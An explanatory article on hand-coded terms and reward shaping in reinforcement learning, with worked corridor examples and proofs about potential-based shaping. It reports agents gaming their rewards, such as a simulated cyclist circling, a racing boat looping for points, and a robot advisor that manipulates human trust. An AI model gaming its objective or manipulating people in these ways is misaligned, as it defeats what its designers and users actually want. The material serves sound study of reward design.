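# Hard-coded biases and reward shaping in learned agents' objectives

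## What is a hand-coded term in a learned agent's objective?

A hand-coded term is a fixed quantity or rule that a designer, rather than the learning process, adds to what a learning program optimises or to how it chooses its moves. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the program is called an agent and learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward is meant to express what the designer wants, for example +1 for winning a game. Designers often add a small bonus for progress, a penalty for an act they dislike, a fixed preference for winning over drawing, or a rule that forbids some moves. Designers of chess programs, simulated robots and language models all use such terms.

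### A corridor of ten steps

*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Murphy, 2024), illustrates the field's basic vocabulary with a short row of cells. The example here is a slightly longer row, a corridor of eleven cells numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 10. The state is the cell the agent is in. The two actions are a step left and a step right, and a step left in cell 0 leaves the agent where it is. Every step earns a reward of 0 except the step into cell 10, which earns 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

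What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. If r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets a reward of 0 on each of its first nine steps and 1 on its tenth, so its return is 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. An agent that wanders and arrives on the 110th step gets a return of about 0.334.

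A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. For the policy "always step right", some of the action values in the corridor are as follows.

| Cell | Q for a step right | Q for a step left | Gap |
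|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9135 | 0.9044 | 0.0091 |
| 5 | 0.9606 | 0.9415 | 0.0191 |
| 9 | 1.0000 | 0.9801 | 0.0199 |

An agent with these numbers would need nothing else, since it could pick the larger one in every cell. The gaps are small because a step left delays the agent only briefly. They also depend on the discount factor. Murphy points out that in his own row of cells, the two actions are equal everywhere when γ = 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, and differ only in the cell next to the goal when γ = 0.

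Of course the agent does not start out with the table. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the cell the agent has just entered, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. If all the estimates start at 0, the bracket is 0 on every step until the agent enters cell 10. An agent that picks left and right with equal chance needs 110 steps on average to get there, or 10,100 in a corridor ten times as long. The first success changes only the estimate for stepping right from cell 9, and the updates spread back towards the start one cell at a time over later episodes. This is the problem of sparse reward, in which a reward that is zero almost everywhere gives the agent almost nothing to learn from.

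### Where the designer's judgement gets in

The reward of 1 at the end of the corridor is the task reward, which expresses what the designer wants achieved. The training objective is the quantity the learning algorithm is designed to increase. So far the two are identical, but the designer can make them differ, and can also alter things other than the training objective.

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sorts methods for advising a learning agent by the stage that the advice affects: the reward, the value function, the policy or the final decision. For terms that a designer fixes in advance, a slightly different division is more convenient: a term can change the reward during training, set the starting values, change the evaluation or move choice when the trained agent plays, or ban certain actions.

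The most direct method is to change the training reward. The designer adds a shaping term F to the task reward R, and the agent trains on the sum, R′ = R + F. In the corridor, F might be 0.1 for every step to the right. The agent now gets a signal from its first step to the right, whereas before it might have wandered for a hundred steps without one. The agent may, however, learn to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020), a review, warns of this, and one family of bonuses, potential-based shaping, is designed to rule it out.

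The designer can also leave the rewards alone and change the starting values. Instead of filling the table with zeros, the designer can start both actions in cell k at k/10, a guess that cells further right are better. The first time the agent steps right from cell 5, the bracket in the Q-learning rule is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094; for a step left, it is 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.104. The estimate for "right" therefore goes up and the one for "left" goes down, well before the agent has seen the goal. With enough visits to each cell, experience overwrites the guess. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, given the same experiences, a Q-learner with such starting values makes the same updates as one that receives a potential-based bonus built from the same guesses.

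A term added only at play works differently, because the agent has no chance to learn to compensate for it. Najar and Chetouani describe a method in which the agent picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + wH(s, a), where H scores the actions by someone's preference, w is its weight, and the learned values Q are unchanged. In the work they describe, H is a model of a human trainer's feedback, but a designer can also write it by hand. Suppose the designer adds a fixed amount in favour of stepping left. An amount of 0.005 doesn't change the agent's choices, since the smallest gap between the two actions in any cell is 0.0091. An amount of 0.05 is larger than every gap in the corridor, so even a perfectly trained agent keeps walking into the wall in cell 0 for ever. A well-known setting of this kind in chess programs is contempt, which makes a draw count as better or worse than its normal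 value.

A ban is cruder. The designer removes an action from the list of options, for instance "left" in cell 0, where it only bumps the wall. Researchers who train neural-network policies call this action masking. They apply the mask when converting the network's outputs into probabilities, so that the agent never picks an invalid action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), by Huang and Ontañón, contrasts masking with the common alternative of a negative reward for invalid actions. A large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh that penalty, but it cannot make the agent take a masked action. A less obvious reason to mask is that, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), a network that has to learn to avoid invalid actions in the states it visits can end up suppressing valid ones in states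 it has not visited yet, because it uses the same internal features for both sets of states.

Bans require more knowledge from the designer, though. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a rule for pruning actions using imperfect estimates of their values. If each estimate is off by at most e, the rule never removes the best action, and it removes every action that is worse than the best by more than 4e. To rule out "left" in every cell of the corridor this way, a designer would need estimates accurate to within about 0.002. Common sense gives the same answer with much less effort here, but few tasks are as transparent as a corridor.

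### Why designers do it

Designers usually add a hand-coded term because the reward is sparse. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a soccer game in which the player is rewarded or punished only after a goal. Even then, the learner has to work out which of a long string of actions led to the goal. Animal trainers face much the same difficulty. An untrained dog may roll, fetch and sit on separate occasions, but it will hardly ever do all three in the right order by chance. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* argues that random exploration is inefficient for such sequences, whatever learning rule the animal uses.

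The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where it means rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour that the trainer wants. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, B. F. Skinner first used the word in his article "How to Teach Animals". Robot researchers adopted the idea in the 1990s, and Lu and colleagues list early uses, including a robot that learned to press keys and a group of mobile robots that learned to forage.

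Reward shaping borrows from animal training, but people who design learned agents have not always kept the trainers' practice of withdrawing rewards for intermediate steps. A dog trainer stops rewarding a roll once the dog rolls reliably, then rewards only a fetch that follows a roll, whereas a bonus in a reward function stays until someone removes it.

Limited computing time is a closely related motive. Given enough time, the corridor agent would find the goal without help, and so would many agents in harder tasks. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) says that researchers originally saw reward shaping as a way to make difficult problems solvable when learning would otherwise take infeasibly long, but that careless shaping can slow the search for the best policy or prevent the agent from finding it. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing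 Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reasonably points out that shaping helps more in environments where the agent is more likely to waste time exploring pointless areas.

Sometimes, however, the designer wants something that the task reward leaves out. In the simulations of *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a robot advises a human whether to wear protective gear at a series of sites. With the task reward alone, the robot's best policy was to reverse its advice once the human's trust crossed a threshold, which the paper calls manipulative. Adding a reward for gaining trust made the robot give the trustworthy recommendation under a wider range of conditions, but moderately reduced task performance. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) likewise adds a reward term to bring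 in ethical preferences.

This last motive differs in kind from the other two, and people who overlook the difference can easily misunderstand each other. A designer who adds a bonus to save time wants the finished agent to behave as if the bonus had never existed, so any change to the final policy is a failure. A designer who adds a reward for trust wants the final policy to change and will accept lower task reward in exchange.

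### Optimisation pressure

How much a hand-coded term matters also depends on optimisation pressure, which is how thoroughly training or search finds behaviour that scores highly on the objective. More training, larger models and deeper search all increase optimisation pressure.

More training gives the agent more chances to find high-scoring behaviour and correct its estimates. Model size hardly matters in the corridor, where a small table can represent every possible policy. Realistic tasks have far too many states for a table, so the agent uses a neural network instead, and a small network may be unable to represent the policy that scores best.

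Search means that the agent looks ahead through possible sequences of moves before it picks one. In the corridor, an agent that looks nine moves ahead from cell 0 finds a task reward of zero at the end of every sequence, so its move depends entirely on any hand-written evaluation of the final cells. If it looks ten moves ahead, one of the 1,024 possible sequences reaches the goal, so the task reward can also affect its choice.

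Researchers have defined optimization pressure in different ways. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define "optimization power" as the effective search space of policies available to the agent. They vary it by changing the model size, the number of training steps, how finely the agent can act and how well it can observe. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a single number instead. In one of their two versions, the agent gets a reward for acting randomly, with weight α, and the pressure is e^(−α). When α is large, the agent acts almost at random and the pressure is close to 0. As α approaches 0, the pressure approaches 1 and the agent acts only to maximize its objective.

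When a designer adds a bonus to the task reward, the training objective becomes a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can diverge from what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a pattern in which a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training but stops doing so under strong optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often something similar happens in small artificial environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward was lower at full optimisation pressure than at some weaker pressure. However, their proxies were mixtures of randomly drawn reward functions, whereas a designer's bonus is an informed guess about what helps, so we can't assume the figure applies to such bonuses.

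The corridor makes it plausible that the same hand-coded term helps a weak learner and harms a strong one. An agent that would otherwise wander at random has a lot to gain from 0.1 per step to the right, while an agent that finds the best policy for any objective will find the best policy for this one, whatever that turns out to be. But a strong learner might equally well outgrow the term, as the Q-learner outgrows its starting values, in which case the term would have helped the learner early on without harming it later.

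## When does an added bonus change which behaviour is best?

A bonus changes which behaviour is best if the agent can collect enough of it by doing something other than the task, often by going round in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Circles of the right size are also physically very stable on a bicycle, which probably encouraged this behaviour.

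Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, reported a similar case from robot soccer. Beginners rarely score, so the designers added a reward for reaching the ball. According to Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the robot "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly, and never tries to score. In Parr's slightly different version of the bicycle story, a bonus for balancing outweighs the reward for arriving. The original bicycle paper blamed the one-sided progress bonus, and Klassen (2016) quotes its explanation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

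The best-known case is the racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) cites the boat as an example of a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That is a little misleading, because the score was the game's own and OpenAI had added nothing to it, so the researchers couldn't have recovered a better reward by removing a bonus. However, the boat gained from its loop in the same way as the bicycle did.

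More training doesn't fix this kind of failure. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recreated the bicycle's problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent's performance got worse with time as it learned that it could keep collecting the bonus.

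In another case from the same paper, a similar bonus did much less damage. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible, and it got a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning. An agent that repeats itself for ever to collect this bonus also keeps the pole up, as the designer wanted. The bonus still changes which policy is best, because a perfectly upright pole isn't leaning, so an agent that holds it there earns no bonus.

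### How large a bonus is too large?

The corridor of ten steps allows an exact answer. The discount factor is again 0.99, and the goal pays 1 on the tenth step. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right and, like Randløv and Alstrøm, charges nothing for a step back. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets

0.99⁹ + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.914 + 0.956 ≈ 1.87

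Now consider an agent that walks to cell 9, just short of the goal, and then shuttles between cells 8 and 9 for ever. Its first nine steps earn about 0.865 in bonuses. After that it earns nothing on each step back and 0.1 on each step forward, so its return is

0.865 + 0.1 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹² + 0.99¹⁴ + …) ≈ 0.865 + 4.545 ≈ 5.41

The agent that never finishes gets almost three times as much as the one that does the task.

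To find the bonus at which this starts to happen, call the bonus b and compare the two agents from cell 9 onwards, since they do the same thing until then. Stepping into the goal pays 1 + b. Shuttling pays nothing now, b on the next step, nothing on the one after, and so on, which adds up to b(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = bγ/(1 − γ²). Shuttling is better when this exceeds 1 + b, or

b > (1 − γ²) / (γ² + γ − 1) ≈ 0.0205

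So a bonus of about a fiftieth of the goal reward, much smaller than a designer might guess, is enough to make shuttling better than going to the goal. With a bonus of 0.05, the ten bonuses on the way to the goal add up to only half the reward for getting there, yet shuttling returns 2.70 and going to the goal returns 1.39. The outcome depends on how much the agent could collect if it never stopped, which a designer who pictures only the intended route won't consider.

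The threshold also depends heavily on the discount factor. It is about 0.27 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.002 for γ = 0.999, because an endless supply of small bonuses is worth more when future rewards are discounted less. Without discounting, no bonus size is safe. Klassen gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1, a step forward earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 1, so an agent that repeats the pair often enough can collect more than the goal reward, or any other finite sum.

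A fixed amount added at every step, whichever way the agent goes, can also change which behaviour is best. Designers often penalise the agent for each step so that it will hurry. In the plain corridor this is harmless, because reaching the goal is the quickest way to end the penalties. But if there is also an exit to the left of cell 0 that ends the episode with no reward, the agent may do better by leaving. With a penalty of c per step, going to the goal returns about 0.914 − 9.56c and leaving at once returns −c, so leaving is better when c is above about 0.107. For c = 0.11, leaving returns −0.11 and going to the goal returns −0.138.

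A bonus for every step has the opposite effect, because it rewards the agent for making the episode last. A designer might add one to encourage a walking robot to stay upright. If the corridor agent gets a bonus of d on every step, then reaching the goal from cell 9 is worth 1 + d, while staying in the corridor for ever is worth d/(1 − γ) = 100d. Staying is better if d is above 1/99 (about 0.0101). This is roughly half the threshold for the one-sided bonus, because an agent that shuttles collects the one-sided bonus only on every second step.

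### Potential-based shaping

Shuttling pays because the agent keeps its bonus when it steps back. An obvious repair is to charge 0.1 for each step to the left. Shuttling then returns only 0.82, and going to the goal still returns 1.87. Ng and colleagues found the general version of this repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential whenever it moves from a state s to a state s′:

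F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential is a bit like height on a hillside, in that the agent gains a bonus for climbing and loses it when it comes back down. Their theorem is that if F has this form, a policy is optimal for the task reward plus F exactly when it is optimal for the task reward alone. This holds for any choice of Φ, even a bad one, subject to some conditions on how episodes end.

The proof is short. Take any path that the agent might follow, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted shaping rewards along it:

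[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. So do the two terms in Φ(s₂), and likewise for every state in between. What is left is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term tends to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. It is exactly zero if the episode ends in a state with potential zero. In both cases, the agent's total gain from shaping is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it started. This amount is the same for every policy, so shaping gives none of them an advantage. The argument holds for each path separately, so it also covers environments with random transitions.

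Klassen sets out a different proof, which starts from the Bellman equation. This equation says that the value of an action under the best policy, Q*(s, a), is the expected reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ where Q* used to be. Hence the best action values in the shaped task are

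Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for the value of any policy, not only the optimal one. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies from a given state, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. This is useful because agents in realistic tasks rarely reach the optimum.

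In the corridor, let Φ be −0.1 times the distance to the goal. The potential is −1.0 in cell 0, −0.1 in cell 9 and 0 at the goal. A step right now gives a bonus of 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1.0 = 0.109 from cell 0 and 0.1 from cell 9, so the agent gets about as much encouragement as before. But a step left from cell 9 gives −0.098. An agent that reaches the goal gains a discounted total of exactly 1.0 from shaping. So does an agent that shuttles for ever, and so does one that keeps walking into the wall in cell 0, because each bump gives 0.99 × (−1.0) + 1.0 = 0.01 and the discounted sum is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.0.

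| Training reward | Straight to the goal | Shuttling between cells 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.91 | 0 |
| Plus 0.02 per step right | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Plus 0.1 per step right | 1.87 | 5.41 |
| Plus 0.1 per step right, minus 0.1 per step left | 1.87 | 0.82 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | 1.91 | 1.00 |

The gap is 0.91 in both the first and last rows, and it would stay the same if the potential were a thousand times larger.

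Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount and use a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as in the fourth row of the table. This does no harm in the corridor with that potential, but it isn't guaranteed to be harmless in general, because it adds an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step. Suppose the designer badly overrates cell 9 and gives it a potential of 5, with 0 everywhere else. Without the discount, an agent in cell 9 loses 5 when it moves to the goal and collects the reward of 1, for a return of −4. If it shuttles in and out of cell 9 instead, it alternately loses and regains 5, for a return of about −2.51, so it prefers to shuttle. With the discount, going to the goal still returns −4 but shuttling returns −5, so the agent prefers the goal.

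### Are there other safe bonuses?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment. In Parr's words, for a bonus that is not potential-based "there will exist an MDP that exploits this". (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment, made up of its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.)

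With the one-sided bonus of 0.1, an agent in cell 0 that steps right and then left earns 0.1, while one that bumps into the wall twice earns nothing. Both are in cell 0 after two steps. Suppose a different two-step task pays 0.05 for staying in cell 0 throughout. The agent should stay, but it will step right and back instead, because the bonus is larger than the task's reward. A designer can construct such a task whenever two routes of the same length, with the same start and finish, earn different amounts of bonus, so the bonus must be equal on all such routes to rule out the problem. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to physics, where the energy needed to move an object against gravity depends on the end points and not on the path. They prove that, when episodes never end, a reward that gives every path from a given state the same return must be potential-based.

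The converse applies to a designer who knows nothing about the environment, as Harutyunyan and colleagues say in a footnote. Real designers nearly always know something, but knowing only which moves are possible may help less than one would hope. Jenner and colleagues considered a designer who can rule out certain transitions, for example because a wall separates two squares of a grid. Under fairly general conditions on the remaining transitions, potential-based shaping is still the only additive reward that preserves the best policies for every task reward.

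A flat bonus of 0.1 per step is harmless in a corridor where the agent can only move right, but this isn't a counterexample, because the bonus is potential-based there. If the goal has potential 0, Φ(9) = −0.1, Φ(8) = −0.199 and so on backwards, each step right earns a bonus of exactly 0.1. In the ordinary corridor, the same potentials would also penalise stepping left, which the flat bonus doesn't do.

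Knowing the task reward helps a lot more. A one-sided bonus of 0.02 is not potential-based, but it leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged because it is below the threshold of 0.0205. The designer can only be sure of this after working out the size of the goal reward, the discount factor and the possible loops. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, which is larger than the potential-based family. But a designer who knows a task well enough to check a bonus against its best policy may not need a learning agent to find that policy. Potential-based shaping is attractive because it preserves the best policy without this check.

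### How episodes end

The proof leaves a term γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on where and when the episode ends. For the theorem to hold in a task that ends, the designer must set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Lu and colleagues include this condition in their definition of the potential, and Klassen requires it when there is no discounting.

The condition is easy to forget, as the per-step bonus from earlier in the section shows. A bonus of d on every step has the potential-based form if every state, including the goal, has the potential Φ = −d/(1 − γ), because then γΦ − Φ = d. For d = 0.02 the potential is −2 everywhere. An agent that stays in the corridor for ever gains exactly 2 from shaping, as the theorem requires. For an agent that walks to the goal, the shaping total also includes the term 0.99¹⁰ × (−2) ≈ −1.81, which is about twice the size of the goal reward's value.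 If the designer sets the potential of the goal to zero instead, the last step gives a bonus of 2 rather than 0.02. This makes up for all the bonuses the agent loses by finishing, and the returns become 2.91 for reaching the goal and 2 for staying. A per-step penalty breaks the condition in the same way, with the sign reversed.

Some proofs seem not to need the condition because they treat the end of an episode as a state that leads back to itself forever, where the agent keeps collecting a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ on every step. With discounting, these rewards add up to −Φ and cancel the leftover term. But training code usually stops the episode at the goal, so the agent never receives these rewards.

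Time limits can cause the same problem, because many training programs cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Suppose the designer who gave cell 9 a potential of 5 stops each episode after 51 steps. An agent that goes to the goal gains nothing from shaping and earns a return of 0.91. An agent that shuttles is in cell 9 when time runs out, so it keeps 0.99⁵¹ × 5 ≈ 2.99. The designer can prevent this by treating the cut-off as an end and setting the potential there to zero, so that the shuttling agent no longer keeps the 2.99. The best action may then depend on the time remaining, so the agent needs to know how much time it has. A long enough limit makes the problem negligible, because a discount factor of 0.99 reduces any reasonable potential to almost nothing after 10,000 steps, the limit in the grid experiment.

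### Potentials for actions, changing potentials and several players

A potential over states can express "cell 7 is a good place to be" but not "step right in cell 7". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials over pairs of a state and an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the formula as

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The same cancellation goes through, but now the term left over is −Φ(s₀, a₀), and this does depend on something the agent chooses, namely its first action. The action values that the agent learns are too low by Φ(s, a), which is a different amount for each action.

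Suppose the designer advises the corridor agent to step right, with a potential of 0.05 for "right" and 0 for "left" in every cell. For the policy of always stepping right, the true values in cell 0 are 0.9135 for "right" and 0.9044 for "left", but the learned values are 0.8635 and 0.9044. If the agent picks the action with the larger learned value, it steps left, the opposite of what the designer advised. It has to add the potential back when it chooses, picking the action with the largest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the true values. The fixed preference in the previous section was also added at play, but it distorted values that were already correct.

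The other extension lets the potential change while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the formula includes the time of each visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The potential can change in any way, as long as the program subtracts the same value when the agent leaves a state that it added when the agent arrived. If the program revises the potential in between and subtracts the new value, the terms no longer cancel. For example, if the agent enters cell 9 when the cell's potential is 0.5, and the program lowers the potential to 0.2 before the agent leaves, the agent keeps about 0.3 of extra reward. This bookkeeping error is easy to make when the potential is a learned estimate that changes after every step. Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions to turn an arbitrary bonus into a potential-based one.

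Many agents with hand-coded terms in their objectives play against other agents, so which policy is best depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for a best policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged in games with any number of players, including games in which one player's gain is not another's loss, and that each player can have its own potential function. They also proved the converse, that any other shaping term may change the equilibria in some game. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of the first result while Lu and colleagues' article was under review.

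Lu and colleagues work through the action values, but the cancellation argument gives the same result more quickly. If the other players' policies are held fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent task, in which its shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the starting state whatever it does. It therefore gains from changing its policy in the shaped game only if it would gain from the same change in the original game. This holds for each player.

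This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent, because a game can have several equilibria, some much better for the players than others. The theorem ensures that shaping creates no new equilibria, but shaping can still change which one the players reach. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and both arrangements are equilibria with or without shaping. A potential that favours the left side can affect which of the two they learn.

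### A bonus as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping can also be understood as harmless because a good initial guess at the values could do everything it does. Wiewiora showed this equivalence between shaping and starting values, and the proof uses only the Q-learning rule.

Take two agents that learn from the same sequence of experiences. The first starts with action values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Suppose that up to some moment both have made the same total change, Δ(s, a), to each of their estimates. On the next step, the first agent's correction is proportional to

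r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and the second agent's is proportional to

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can come out of the maximum. The two expressions are then identical, so both agents make the same correction. Neither agent has made any changes at the start, so by induction their changes always agree.

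In the previous section, the corridor agent started with a value of k/10 in each cell k, and its first step right from cell 5 produced a correction of 0.094 times the learning rate. An agent that starts with values of zero and has a shaping potential of Φ(k) = k/10 makes the same correction, because its shaping reward for that step is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094. The goal's potential must be zero here too, because the program always treats the value of a finished episode as zero. If Φ(10) were 1, the two agents' corrections would differ on the step into the goal.

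The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses by comparing actions within a state therefore gives both agents the same probability of choosing each action. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking a random action now and then, and choosing actions with probabilities that depend on the gaps between their estimates. The last two are the most common ways of exploring. Wiewiora's proof is for Q-learning, but he says it extends to related algorithms, including Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used for their bicycle.

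For an agent with a table, then, a designer can skip the shaping reward and set the table's starting values to Φ, which is simpler and has the same effect. This only works for a fixed potential, since the designer sets starting values only once.

An initial guess is harder to preserve in a neural network than in a table. In a table, the guess for cell 7 stays as the designer set it until the agent visits cell 7. A network has no separate entry for each state, so the designer would first have to train it to output Φ. After that, every update in a state the agent visits could also shift the estimates for states it has never seen, and the initial guess could be lost before it helped the agent. A shaping reward avoids this problem because Φ sits outside the network, where updates can't alter it. Wiewiora thought that shaping might still offer some benefit over starting values in tasks with continuous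 states, or for agents with a restricted representation of the state, but he left the analysis to others.

Part of the equivalence still holds if the designer adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed offset and uses the sum as the estimate. The algebra above still applies, so the error in each estimate is the same as with a shaping reward, and the offset has no weights for training to adjust. The equivalence is not guaranteed if the designer instead trains the network to imitate Φ, which is the more obvious way to give it a head start.

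The theorem holds for networks as well as tables. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy, so it preserves the ranking even among the limited set of policies that a small network can represent. But the theorem only concerns which policies are best, and with a network it is much less certain which one training will find. With shaping, the network has to approximate Q − Φ rather than Q. If Φ is a good guess, the difference may be smaller and smoother than Q, and easier to learn. If Φ jumps arbitrarily from state to state, the network has to reproduce the jumps to cancel them. In both cases it makes different errors than it would without shaping, and it may well settle on a different policy.

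Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the established guarantee applies to fixed potentials, but in modern systems both the learner and the guidance change during training. The survey examines what the guarantee requires when a system reuses stored experience, learns from its own estimates or rescales its rewards. According to the survey, it is unresolved how the learner's stability relates to how fast the shaping changes.

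Some of these practices can undo the cancellation. Programmers often clip rewards, for instance to the range from −1 to 1, to keep training stable. Suppose the potential falls by 5 when the agent drops off a ledge and rises by 1 on each of the five steps back up. Without discounting, the bonuses for the round trip should sum to zero. After clipping, the drop gives −1 and the climb still gives +5, so the agent gains 4 each time it jumps off and climbs back up.

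## When does shaping speed learning up, and when does it slow it down?

Potential-based shaping can make an agent learn much faster or much slower, even when the bonuses cancel exactly. The guarantee covers the total reward over an episode, but most learning algorithms update after single steps or short runs of steps, before the bonuses have cancelled. Shaping speeds learning up if these early updates push the agent towards good behaviour and slows it down otherwise.

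Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, treat the final policy and the speed of learning as separate questions. They use a language model's score of the agent's progress as the potential, so shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged however bad the scores are. They confirmed this on a three-state task by comparing all four possible policies. That comparison requires no exploration, so it doesn't measure how fast an agent learns, which they leave to later work. They do say that a poor potential "can only slow learning".

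Shaping can slow learning enormously. Suppose the designer of the ten-step corridor gets the direction wrong and gives cell k a potential of −k/10, with 0 at the goal. Stepping right from cell 0 now earns −0.099, while bumping into the wall earns 0. A Q-learner whose estimates start at zero soon prefers left in cell 0, and the rewards in the other cells also favor left. Once it prefers left in every cell, a learner that acts at random on one step in ten steps right only about one time in twenty. It then needs about seven trillion steps on average to get from cell 0 to the goal, compared with 110 for an agent that picks left and right with equal chance.

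### The first few updates

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a Q-learner's first updates point the right way. Suppose all its estimates start at the same value Q₀. After its first step the agent moves the estimate towards R′ + γQ₀, where R′ is the task reward plus the bonus for that step. The estimate therefore rises if

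R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if R′ is smaller. A useful bonus should put R′ above this threshold when the agent moves to a state with higher potential and below it when the agent moves to a lower one. Standing still should not raise the estimate either.

Even a perfect potential can fail this test. Let Φ be the true value of each cell under the best policy, so that each step right in the corridor earns 0 and bumping into the wall in cell 0 earns −0.0091. If the estimates start at 0, a single bump makes the agent prefer right. If they start at −1, the bump moves its estimate towards −0.9991, which is higher than −1, so the agent prefers the wall and keeps bumping into it until it happens to explore. If they start at 1, trying either action lowers that action's estimate, so the agent has to alternate between the two many times before the difference shows.

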